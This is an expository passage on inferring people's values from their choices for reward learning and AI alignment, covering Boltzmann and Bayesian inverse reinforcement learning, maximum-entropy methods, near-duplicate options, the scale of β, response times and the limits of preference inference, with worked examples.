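The dry days no longer cancel, because they help determine the error rate. B does much better than before because the onlooker no longer requires it to predict the choices. The same twenty mornings favour A by half a million to one or by 14 to one, depending on the error rate, which nobody observed.

A Bayesian would average over the possible error rates instead of picking the best one. If every ε between 0 and 0.5 is equally likely in advance, the ratio is about 32. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and estimates language models' preferences and error parameters together from their decisions in a multi-round game. If errors could explain the observed choices, the preference estimates then become more uncertain.

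### When one choice affects the next

If Tom cycles to work and can't leave his bicycle there, he also has to cycle home. Suppose the morning is dry, but there is an 80 percent chance of rain in the evening. Under A, the ride in is worth 1 and the ride home is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.4 on average, so cycling both ways is worth −0.4 and the bus is better. Under B, cycling both ways is worth 2. With β = 1, Tom takes the bus with probability 0.60 under A and 0.12 under B, so seeing him take it multiplies the odds of A over B by 5. An onlooker who scored only the morning ride would have judged the bus the worse choice under both A and B, and so learned nothing about how Tom values cycling in the rain.

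The *Q-value*, written Q\*(s, a), is the reward for taking action a in situation s, plus the expected total of later rewards if the person acts as well as possible from then on. Many models discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ below 1 for each step of delay. Calculating Q-values requires a model of how actions lead to new situations, and the onlooker must solve the planning problem again for every candidate reward function.

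### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the Q-value where the Boltzmann model has desirability:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) ÷ Σ exp(α Q\*(s, b, R))

where the sum runs over the actions b available in s, and α is their name for β. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward and follows the same policy throughout, so the probabilities of the observed actions multiply. Bayes' rule then combines the product with a prior. If most situations probably have no reward, the prior can favour values near zero. For a task with a few goals, it can favour values near the two extremes.

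When every situation has its own unknown reward, there are too many reward functions to try them all, so Ramachandran and Amir draw a sample from the posterior. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a neighbouring one. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability, the algorithm moves there. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current one's. For Tom, with only A and B on offer and equal priors, the walk would accept every move from B to A but only one in 352 from A to B, so in the long run it would spend 352 times as long at A. The time spent at each reward function approximates its posterior probability, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute the denominator in Bayes' rule. It also saves computation by keeping its current plan and revising it only when a different action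 becomes better.

The denominators of the choice probabilities change with R, so they belong in the ratio. But Ramachandran and Amir's proof that the walk converges quickly treats them as constant.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, using simulated demonstrators who fell somewhat short of the best policy. The average of the sampled reward functions was closer to the true one than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm. They also prove that a machine acting on the result minimizes its expected loss, given the remaining uncertainty, by following the best policy for the average reward function.

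PolicyWalk is too slow for large problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the Boltzmann likelihood but estimate the Q-values first. They then calculate an action's reward as its Q-value minus the discounted average value of the best next action. They also fit a normal distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. On 100 small grid worlds, their 90 percent intervals contained the true reward 90 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for an earlier fast method. The method also learned to play two Atari games from screen images, about as well as a leading method that gives no measure of uncertainty. The demonstrators in the grid worlds were Boltzmann choosers with β = 2, as the method assumed, so these results test the calculation but don't show whether people choose this way.

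Some early methods assumed constant mismatch instead. O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls this assumption "wind shocks". For example, the person takes the best action with probability 0.7, and otherwise the wind blows them in a random direction. As with Ana's lunches under constant mismatch, the data depend directly only on which action is best, not on how much better it is. O'Briant instead adds random noise to the value of each action, as economists do.

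### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. A path's reward is the weighted sum of its features, added up along the way. They require the average features of the predicted paths to equal those of the demonstrated ones. Many probability distributions meet this requirement, and they choose the one with the most entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

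P(path) = exp(w · f) ÷ Z

where w · f is the path's reward and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths. This is the Boltzmann formula again, reached without any account of why people err.

The onlooker estimates the weights by raising the likelihood of the demonstrations step by step. The slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is the observed total of its feature minus the total that the current weights predict. If the onlooker treats each of Tom's mornings as a one-step path and starts from B, the model predicts 14.6 rides in twenty days, 7.3 of them in the rain. Tom made 9, with 2 in the rain, so both weights must decrease. The adjustment stops when the predicted totals match the record, at a weight of 0.85 for riding and −2.23 for rain. These weights make the gap +0.85 on dry days and −1.39 on wet ones. They make the record only 1.3 times as likely as A does, so twenty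 mornings are far too few to distinguish them from A.

The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so listing them all is impractical for long sequences. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end, calculating for each situation the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing. The probability of an action is the fraction of this sum that comes from continuations beginning with that action. They then work forwards from the starting point, using these probabilities to calculate how often the person is expected to visit each situation, and from that the expected features.

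They applied the method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing roads and turns with 22 features. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, their model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 77.3 percent for an action-by-action model like Ramachandran and Amir's, and 72.4 percent for the assumption that drivers take the fastest route. The whole-path model's advantage over the action-by-action one was statistically significant but small.

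The two models can assign different probabilities to the same options. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths between two points, where two of the paths share their first stretch. The whole-path model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives one half to the path that branches off at once and a quarter to each of the others, and these probabilities change if the traveller makes the same trip in reverse. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect, and it is one if the paths are really three separate options. But if the two that start together are almost the same road, one half and two quarters makes sense, as it did for the car and the two buses. The action-by-action model produces that division only when the junctions happen to fall in the right place.

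The whole-path model can misjudge preferences when outcomes are uncertain. For these cases, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies exp(reward) by the chance of each outcome, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose a driver can take a safe road with a reward of 0 or a shortcut with an equal chance of +3 or −3. Both have an average reward of 0, so with β = 1 the Q-value model predicts an even split. The approximation gives the shortcut a weight of (e³ + e⁻³)/2, or about 10, against 1 for the safe road, so it predicts that the driver will take the shortcut 91 percent of the time. An observer who used the approximation would therefore conclude from an even split that the driver dislikes the shortcut.

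### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch as choices

Tom chose between two options that anyone could see. A person who grabs a robot's arm or switches the robot off has also made a choice, but the alternatives are less obvious. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such behaviour with one formula by asking what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's movement. They call the answer to the latter question the *grounding*, written ψ. The probability of choosing c from the choice set C is then

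P(c | R, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

| What the person does | Choice set | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a movement | Every movement the person could have shown | That movement |
| Compares two movements | The two movements on display | That movement |
| Pushes the arm to correct it | Every push the person could have given | The planned movement, smoothly bent to follow the push |
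| Switches the robot off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | Staying where it is, or finishing the planned movement |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Crossing the rug has a reward of −3 under one candidate reward function and 0 under the other. If the owner switches the robot off before it reaches the rug, she has chosen 0 over −2 under the first candidate and 0 over +1 under the second. These gaps are the same as Tom's on a wet day, so her choice shifts the odds by the same factor, 3.275. If she had instead watched two recordings of the robot reaching the goal and preferred the one with a detour to the one across the rug, the gap would have been 3 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, and the factor would have been 0.953/0.5, or about 1.9. Both choices are evidence that she doesn't want the robot to cross the rug, but the strength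 of that evidence depends on the alternatives.

A demonstration usually provides more information than a comparison because the person chose it over many more alternatives. In Jeon and colleagues' rug example, a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal provides no evidence about whether the goal is good, but a demonstration does, because the person could have gone elsewhere. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative to ask for at first, and comparisons were later better for refining the estimate.

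A robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own β, if the kinds of feedback are independent given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues point out that people also choose which kind of feedback to give. For example, an owner who switches the robot off when she could have nudged it indicates that a nudge would not have been enough.

The same scheme applies to language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats an answer written by an expert as a choice among all possible answers to the prompt, and a rater's judgment as a choice between two. The paper notes that the demonstration formula assumes complete knowledge of the available options. For example, if Tom's bicycle was being repaired on four of the eight wet days when he took the bus, those days carry no information and the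 ratio of 352 falls to 3.

### Near-duplicate trajectories

A demonstration's choice set contains a vast number of nearly identical movements, so the problem with the red and blue buses is much larger here. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the Boltzmann probability of the left-hand path from a half to a quarter.

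The duplicates distort inference as well as prediction. Suppose the left side is better by 1 under one candidate, and the right side is better by 1 under another. With a single path on each side and β = 1, either choice shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7 towards the candidate that favours the chosen side. With three paths on the right, choosing the left path shifts the odds by a factor of 4.4, while choosing any of the right paths shifts them by a factor of only 1.7. The onlooker therefore learns too much from the choice of a path with few near-duplicates and too little from the choice of a path with many.

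Bobu and colleagues' correction, which they call LESS, divides each path's exponential by the total similarity between that path and all the paths available, itself included:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) ÷ Σ similarity(path, other path)

A path that resembles no other has a total of 1. Three identical paths have a total of 3 each, so together they count as one option. In the example, every choice again shifts the odds by 2.7. In practice, similarity falls smoothly as the features of two paths diverge, at a rate the analyst sets or estimates from a sample of paths. So the analyst no longer has to sort options into nests, but must list the features that make two paths seem alike to the person choosing.

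To find out whether people choose this way, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Forty saw one good route on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5 percent chose the left one. The other 37 saw the same left route but three similar routes on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent of the second group would choose the left route, and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. In fact, 41 percent did, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

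This is decent evidence against treating similar routes as separate options, but it is weaker than the test suggests. The test treated the first group's 47.5 percent as exact, although it came from only 40 people, 19 of whom made that choice. With sampling error in both groups included, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Participants also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted, and a route drawn on a small grid is very different from a movement of the arm.

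How much LESS helps an observer infer people's values depends on how people actually choose. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who followed either LESS or the Boltzmann model, and in each case inference recovered their values better when it used the model they followed.

They then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Nobody can list every movement of such an arm, so the researchers repeated each inference with ten different random samples of alternatives. When the aim was to keep the mug away from a laptop, and each sample held 100 movements or fewer, LESS gave more consistent estimates from one person's demonstration than the Boltzmann model did. With 300 or more, the two models were equally consistent. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann estimates were more consistent. Bobu and colleagues think this is because a few demonstrations with hardly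 any near-duplicates dominated the Boltzmann estimate every time. If so, the consistency is not evidence of accuracy, which the researchers could not check because they did not know what the 12 people really valued.

Near-duplicates can also distort comparisons, even though each rater sees only two options. This can happen when raters disagree and the analyst fits one reward function to all of them, but not when a single Bradley–Terry model describes all the raters' choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with such disagreement, the fitted scores rank answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins. Suppose answer a beats b 60 percent of the time and c 40 percent of the time, for an average of 50 percent. If the data contain five paraphrases of b instead of one, a's average rises to 57 percent, although the raters'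 preferences haven't changed. Language models produce many paraphrases of their most likely answers, so such imbalances arise easily. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a remedy much like LESS. It gives an answer less weight in the likelihood the more it resembles the others. They prove that adding a near-copy of an answer then changes the fitted rewards only slightly.

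## How the parameters of a choice model are set

Tom's twenty mornings favour values A over B by 352 to 1 if β is 1, but by only 37 to 1 if β is 0.5. The onlooker therefore needs a value for β, but can't estimate one from choices alone without first setting a scale for the rewards.

### The scale of the reward

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every term of the Boltzmann formula unchanged, because

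exp((β/2) × 2u) = exp(βu).

Recording more choices therefore can't determine the scale of the reward. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a careful player in a low-stakes game looks just like an erratic player in a high-stakes game. The noise σ in the probit model has the same problem, but the lapse rate λ and the constant-mismatch rate ε don't, because they are probabilities and do not multiply the reward.

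Some conclusions hold despite this ambiguity. Under values A, Tom minds the rain three times as much as he likes cycling, and this ratio is the same at every β. But if his neighbour avoids wet rides more reliably than he does, she may mind the rain more or just choose more carefully.

The usual remedy is to fix the size of the weights by convention. Suppose Tom's weights are 1 for cycling and −3 for rain, with β = 1. One convention, called unit length, requires the squares of the weights to sum to one, so Tom's weights become 0.32 and −0.95, and β rises to 3.16. Another requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to one, so they become 0.25 and −0.75, and β rises to 4. All three versions predict the same choices, so a published β means little unless the reader knows how the reward was scaled.

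Virk and colleagues assume that the vector of weights has length 1. They estimate the product of β and the weights from the choices, then divide it by its length to get the weights. The length they divide by is their estimate of β. This works only if the choices involve enough different combinations of features to separate the weights, and if the players don't pick every action equally often. Assuming the wrong length changes the estimated β but not the relative sizes of the weights. In their simulations, those relative sizes stayed accurate even when the assumed length was wrong by a factor of ten.

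*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that are never negative and sum to one. The weights are the proportions in which it combines language models that each specialise in one quality, such as coherence or imagery, and they are inferred from a user's choices between outputs. With this convention, the analyst must know in advance whether more or less of each feature is better. Other researchers only set an upper limit on the length of the weights. The limit alone doesn't remove the ambiguity, because one can halve the weights and double β without exceeding it. These researchers therefore also have to fix β.

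Another option is to anchor the scale to something with a known value, such as money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers a grid operator that pays households to change when they use electricity. The operator first learns each household's costs multiplied by its β. It then offers the household two identical schedules with different payments. If the household takes the one that pays a euro more 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so β is ln 4, or about 1.39 per euro. Dividing by β converts the costs to euros, which the operator can compare and add across households.

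Landolt and colleagues chose identical schedules because they simplify the mathematics. But almost everyone can see that an extra euro for the same schedule is better, so the β from such an easy question could be much higher than the β for a household weighing a cold evening against a smaller bill.

### Where the values come from

The most common method is convention. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), earlier work mostly either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or gave it one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Setting β to 1 is harmless if the rewards can take any size, because the estimated rewards grow or shrink to compensate, but it matters when their size is limited. In Shen and colleagues' model, the rewards of two outputs can differ by at most 1, so with β = 1 the probability of choosing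 either output would always be between 0.27 and 0.73, and the model could not describe a user who nearly always picks the clearer text.

Once the scale is fixed, *maximum likelihood* sets β to the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. This can fail badly when there are few choices. If one set of weights ranks the chosen option highest in all five recorded choices, raising β always increases their likelihood, and the estimate goes to infinity. *Cross-validation* guards against this by fitting the model to some of the choices and testing its predictions on the rest. An analyst can also use it to choose λ or the strength of a prior. It can't resolve the scale ambiguity, because rescaled versions of a model predict the held-out choices equally well.

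In *calibration*, researchers ask people to pursue a reward that the researchers already know. For example, a researcher might tell participants how many points each coloured square on a grid is worth and ask which of two routes is better. If participants pick the worse route 12 percent of the time when the gap is 2 points, β is about 1 per point. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers estimated β from four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth, repeating this for each function in turn.

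This procedure assumes that people can adopt a goal on request and that they err as often when pursuing it as when pursuing their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may be hard to satisfy outside some settings. The second can fail even in theory, since the best β for simulated choosers who overestimated their luck varied from one reward function to another, although a single β suited short-sighted choosers across many reward functions.

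*Joint Bayesian inference* puts a prior on β as well as on the values and estimates them together, as the onlooker did when averaging over Tom's possible error rates. Shen and colleagues' prior puts β between about 0.07 and 3.5 with 95 percent probability. They tested the method on simulated users drawn from this prior. After 10 comparisons, the 90 percent intervals for β times the weights contained the true values 88.9 percent of the time. But intervals based on the prior alone did about as well and were about as wide, so the comparisons had added little information.

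Other results show a trade-off. With 100 comparisons or fewer, the joint method's estimated weights varied less across samples of choices than maximum-likelihood estimates did. But at 100 comparisons, language models simulating the users preferred the maximum-likelihood outputs in all three tasks. In summarizing radiology reports, the joint method won only 28 percent of the contests that produced a winner.

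### Separate parameters for people and for questions

Giving each person their own β can account for some raters being more careful than others. But if everyone shares a single reward function, unusual tastes can look like carelessness. Suppose most raters prefer short answers and one consistently prefers long ones. The shared reward will favour short answers, and the best-fitting β for the dissenter will be close to zero, so her judgments will hardly count.

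*Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) criticizes earlier methods that learn only each worker's accuracy. It instead gives each person their own utilities, made up of a consensus and a personal departure from it. The departures come from a few shared patterns, such as a ranking of science fiction novels that some readers follow closely and others ignore. Simpson and Gurevych fix the amount of noise and infer the scale of the utilities, so decisive answers appear as large gaps between utilities instead of a high β. Allowing for personal preferences improved their predictions of the consensus on a dataset of judgments about which arguments are convincing.

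The error parameter can also vary with the question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work in which β depends both on the question and on who answers it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, go further and give every feature its own β in every question. The probability of preferring movement A to movement B is then

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ (fₗ(A) − fₗ(B))))

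where the sum runs over the features. Setting βₗ to zero means that the person ignored feature l when answering.

Suppose a robot carrying coffee can make movement A or movement B. A scores 1 point higher than B for distance from a person but 3 points lower for distance from a laptop. With β = 1 in both cases, someone who considers both distances picks A 12 percent of the time, while someone who considers only the distance from the person picks it 73 percent of the time. A robot that wrongly assumes the chooser considered both distances would interpret a choice of A as evidence that the laptop matters little.

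The robot can't estimate βₗ from choices, because only the product βₗwₗ affects the answer. A person who doesn't care about the laptop answers the same way as one who forgot to look at it. Merker and colleagues therefore set βₗ by instructing the person where to focus. The robot first identifies the features that earlier demonstrations covered poorly. Its prior over the weights is flat for those features, keeps what the demonstrations showed about the other relevant ones, and is concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. Before each question, the robot asks the person to focus on the poorly covered features, then sets βₗ to zero for all the others.

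In simulation, the robot recovered 13 percent more reward after five questions with the improved prior alone than with a standard method. Adding the instruction helped at first when one feature was poorly covered, but the benefit later declined because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the rest. In a study with 12 people, the prior and the instruction each significantly improved the result, and using both improved it further. The researchers told participants what to value and told the robot which features needed attention, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to find those features itself. It also didn't test whether people really ignored the other features. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

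### What response times add

A person who hesitates between two lunches probably finds them similar. The *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a barrier, makes this idea precise. Let v be the desirability gap, which sets the drift, and let the barriers stand at a for the better option and −a for the worse one. If the evidence starts at zero and has one unit of noise,

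P(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The first formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a, so a more cautious person, who has a higher barrier, has a higher β. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) likewise makes sensitivity to reward proportional to caution.

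| Gap v, with a = 1 | Chance of picking the worse option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.25 |

Decision times are most useful when the gap is large. Mismatches are rare at gaps of both 2 and 4, so an observer would need many choices to tell the two apart, but the average decision takes about half as long at the larger gap. When the gap is small, choices are more informative because the mean decision time barely changes with the gap.

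Response times can also separate caution (a) from strength of preference (v). A person with a = 1 and v = 1 and a person with a = 2 and v = 0.5 both pick the better option 88 percent of the time, but the first takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second takes 3.05. If each choice of the better option is scored as 1 and each choice of the worse one as −1, the average score divided by the average time equals v/a. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that this ratio appears in many models of decision making. The log-odds of choosing the better option equal 2av, so the ratio and the log-odds together determine v and a. This resolves the scale ambiguity only because the model fixes the noise at one unit. If one person's evidence is noisier than another's, their gaps are still on different scales.

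Response times are particularly useful when raters are anonymous and disagree. Suppose half of them have a gap of 3 in favour of an answer and half have a gap of 1 against it, so the average gap is 1 in its favour. With a = 1, about 56 percent choose the answer, and fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices gives a gap of only 0.12. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and times together can recover the true average gap, even with one choice per rater, provided all raters have the same a. They also tested their method on 98 people's choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Its estimates came slightly closer than Bradley–Terry's to the average of separate estimates for each person, scoring about 0.998 against 0.993 to 0.994 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

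### ResponseRank

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times without assuming a formula for them. It assumes only that, among similar comparisons by the same person, faster answers usually indicate a larger gap in value between the options.

1. Divide the comparisons into groups within which times are comparable, for example one group per rater.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, and put an artificial item with a gap of zero at the bottom.
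3. Find the reward function that makes these rankings most likely. The probability that a comparison comes first is proportional to exp(gap), and the same rule then applies to those that remain.

The artificial item encodes the ordinary information about which option won, because a winning option should have a gap above zero. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

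On synthetic data in which raters worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons. Shuffling the response times made it perform worse, so the times contributed to its accuracy. Response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better guide to the size of the gap between the two answers. Ranking the pairs by agreement raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 3 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Ranking them by raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

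Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times included more than the time spent choosing, because MultiPref's raters also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge the answers on several qualities and write justifications. Long or difficult texts also take longer to read, whatever the reader thinks of them, and some people work more slowly. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* separates decision time from the time needed to perceive the options and make the response. If a rater takes more care over a medical question than over a joke, her slow choice may reflect the stakes rather than a small gap in value between the options.

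### Setting β too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when the true β is unknown, and give three arguments. When a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A higher β also makes observers more confident in whatever they infer from the choices. And if the person never errs, they argue, the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any β, so a low guess does little harm. Their simulations also favoured low guesses, but inferred each reward function from only five answers.

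The third argument is wrong in general, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If the better option is actually ahead by 1, a candidate that puts it ahead by 3 gives the correct choice a higher probability at every positive β. An observer who sets β too low will tend to prefer such exaggerated candidates, and more data can strengthen that preference.

Suppose Tom often chooses between two trains, one of which is 1 unit faster but half a unit less comfortable. He gives speed and comfort a weight of 0.5 each, so the faster train is better by 0.25. His true β is 4, so he takes the faster train 73 percent of the time. The table shows what happens when the observer's β is right, four times too low or four times too high. The middle column gives the effect of seeing Tom take the comfortable train once, when the only alternative to his true weights is 0.25 for speed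 and 0.75 for comfort. The last column gives the maximum-likelihood estimate after thousands of choices, with the weights required to sum to one.

| Assumed β | One comfortable trip shifts the odds towards the rival by | Estimated weight for speed after thousands of trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 4 (correct) | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 49 | 0.375 |

With a single choice, the high guess is more dangerous, because one trip that goes against Tom's values leads the observer to almost rule those values out. The low guess leaves the observer close to their prior, which is safe as long as the prior is reasonable. After thousands of trips, the low guess is much worse. Tom takes the faster train 73 percent of the time, and with β = 1 that implies the faster train is better by a full unit, so the observer concludes that he doesn't care about comfort at all. With the high guess, the observer estimates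 the weight he puts on comfort at 0.375, which is closer to the truth.

An observer with that much data can avoid guessing by also seeing Tom make another kind of choice. When two trains differ only in speed, by 1 unit, Tom takes the faster one 88 percent of the time, so β times the weight for speed is 2. Given the odds from the first pair of trains, β times the weight for comfort is also 2. Since the weights sum to one, β must be 4.

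## What proofs show that choices alone cannot reveal

The observer could work out Tom's β from his choices between trains only by assuming the Boltzmann formula and a positive β. If β may be negative, the same choices support the opposite conclusion about his values, because

exp(βu) = exp((−β) × (−u)).

A traveller who likes speed and usually takes the train he likes behaves exactly like one who hates speed and usually takes the train he hates. We cannot tell them apart, however many choices we observe.

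### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that the problem goes well beyond the Boltzmann formula. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is any rule for turning a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The behaviour is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation the person could face. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

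Suppose Ana always takes soup on cold days and a sandwich on warm days, and these choices are the best ones under a reward function R. Three kinds of explanation fit her policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What Ana wants on a cold day |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the most reward | R | Soup |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the least reward | −R | The sandwich |
| Indifferent: soup on cold days and a sandwich on warm ones, whatever the reward | Any | Could be anything |

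The last row is the whole proof of their first theorem. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and follow the policy. Watching Ana for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes the onlooker knows her complete policy.

The *regret* of a machine that tries to serve Ana is how far its results fall short of the best it could have achieved by her values. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever the machine does, some reward function that Ana's behaviour can't rule out gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

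### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When many theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The usual prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. Their argument against this prior has four steps.

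1. Take any planner and reward function that fit Ana's policy. A short extra program can apply one to the other and write out the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation of it.
2. Starting from the policy, a short program can build an explanation in which the planner just follows the policy and every reward is zero. Another can build one in which Ana always takes the action with the most immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
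3. Both explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one, although neither is any use for finding out what she wants.
4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes hardly any more program. If the right explanation is that Ana likes soup and is a little forgetful, an explanation of similar length reverses all her values.

How small "slightly" is depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest program, so the result applies only to languages in which steps like these are short.

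Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right explanation is much more complex than the useless ones. Their argument for this is informal, and the first three steps don't establish it. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation must specify how strong this bias is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the right explanation seems to need information that the policy doesn't contain.

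This part of the argument is weak. Biases affect what people do, so the policy is complex too, and a faithful account of Ana's goals and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. Even a small advantage in length would then matter a great deal, because an explanation 20 bits shorter than its rival starts out about a million times as probable. The fourth step is harder to reject because it doesn't rely on the conjecture. Either an explanation or its reverse may be a few bits shorter because of the programming language, not because of anything about Ana.

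### Three replies

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people value, or how well they pursue it, that observation alone can't supply. They call these *normative assumptions*. Every choice model contains some. A Boltzmann model with positive β, for example, includes the assumption that people choose better options more often, which rules out the anti-rational Ana. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they presumably share such assumptions.

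It is unclear how modest the assumptions can be. One reader of Armstrong's informal version of the argument commented that ordinary choices, such as using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich rather than to stab oneself, were reason enough to discard the reversed reward function. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but replied that a great many wrong ones would remain, and that nobody had spelled out the necessary assumptions in enough detail. The result therefore does not rule out inferring values from choices, but the inference depends heavily on the assumptions.

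Another reply is to use evidence other than choices, such as what people say or how their brains work. The same theorem applies if the policy includes speech. When Ana says she regrets the sandwich, her remark is evidence of a mistake only if such remarks are usually true. Knowing the mechanism behind her behaviour doesn't determine her values either. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a different one. Even someone who knows the agent's entire program could describe the switch as coercion, as release from an earlier constraint, or as a change in what the agent enjoys. Evidence other than choices still helps if the assumption linking it to values is easier to accept than one about choices. For example, most people would trust Ana's report of regret more than a formula for her error rate.

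A third reply is to settle for predicting or imitating a person's choices. To predict Ana's lunches, an onlooker doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because every explanation that fits her complete policy makes the same predictions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) draws a similar distinction between learning a reward function only to help a machine imitate someone at a task and learning one to find out what that person wants. The difficulty returns when the machine should do better than the person, because it then has to know which of the person's actions were mistakes.

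### Which wrong choice models do no harm

The onlooker may accept that people choose roughly in line with their values but get the exact rule wrong. Skalse and Abate work out when this error is harmless for three assumed models. In the first, people always act optimally. In the second, they follow the Boltzmann model with Q-values. The third is the *maximum causal entropy* model, a later version of Ziebart's maximum-entropy method. In this model, people maximise their expected reward plus a weight, α, times the entropy of their choices at each step, so they give up some reward to keep their choices varied.

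Skalse and Abate use two standards for when an error in the inferred reward function is harmless. The weaker standard requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same optimal policies, which is enough if the machine can find an optimal policy. The stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the machine can find only a good policy, not an optimal one.

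They prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The third, *potential shaping*, assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. After discounting, the amount added for entering a situation cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it.

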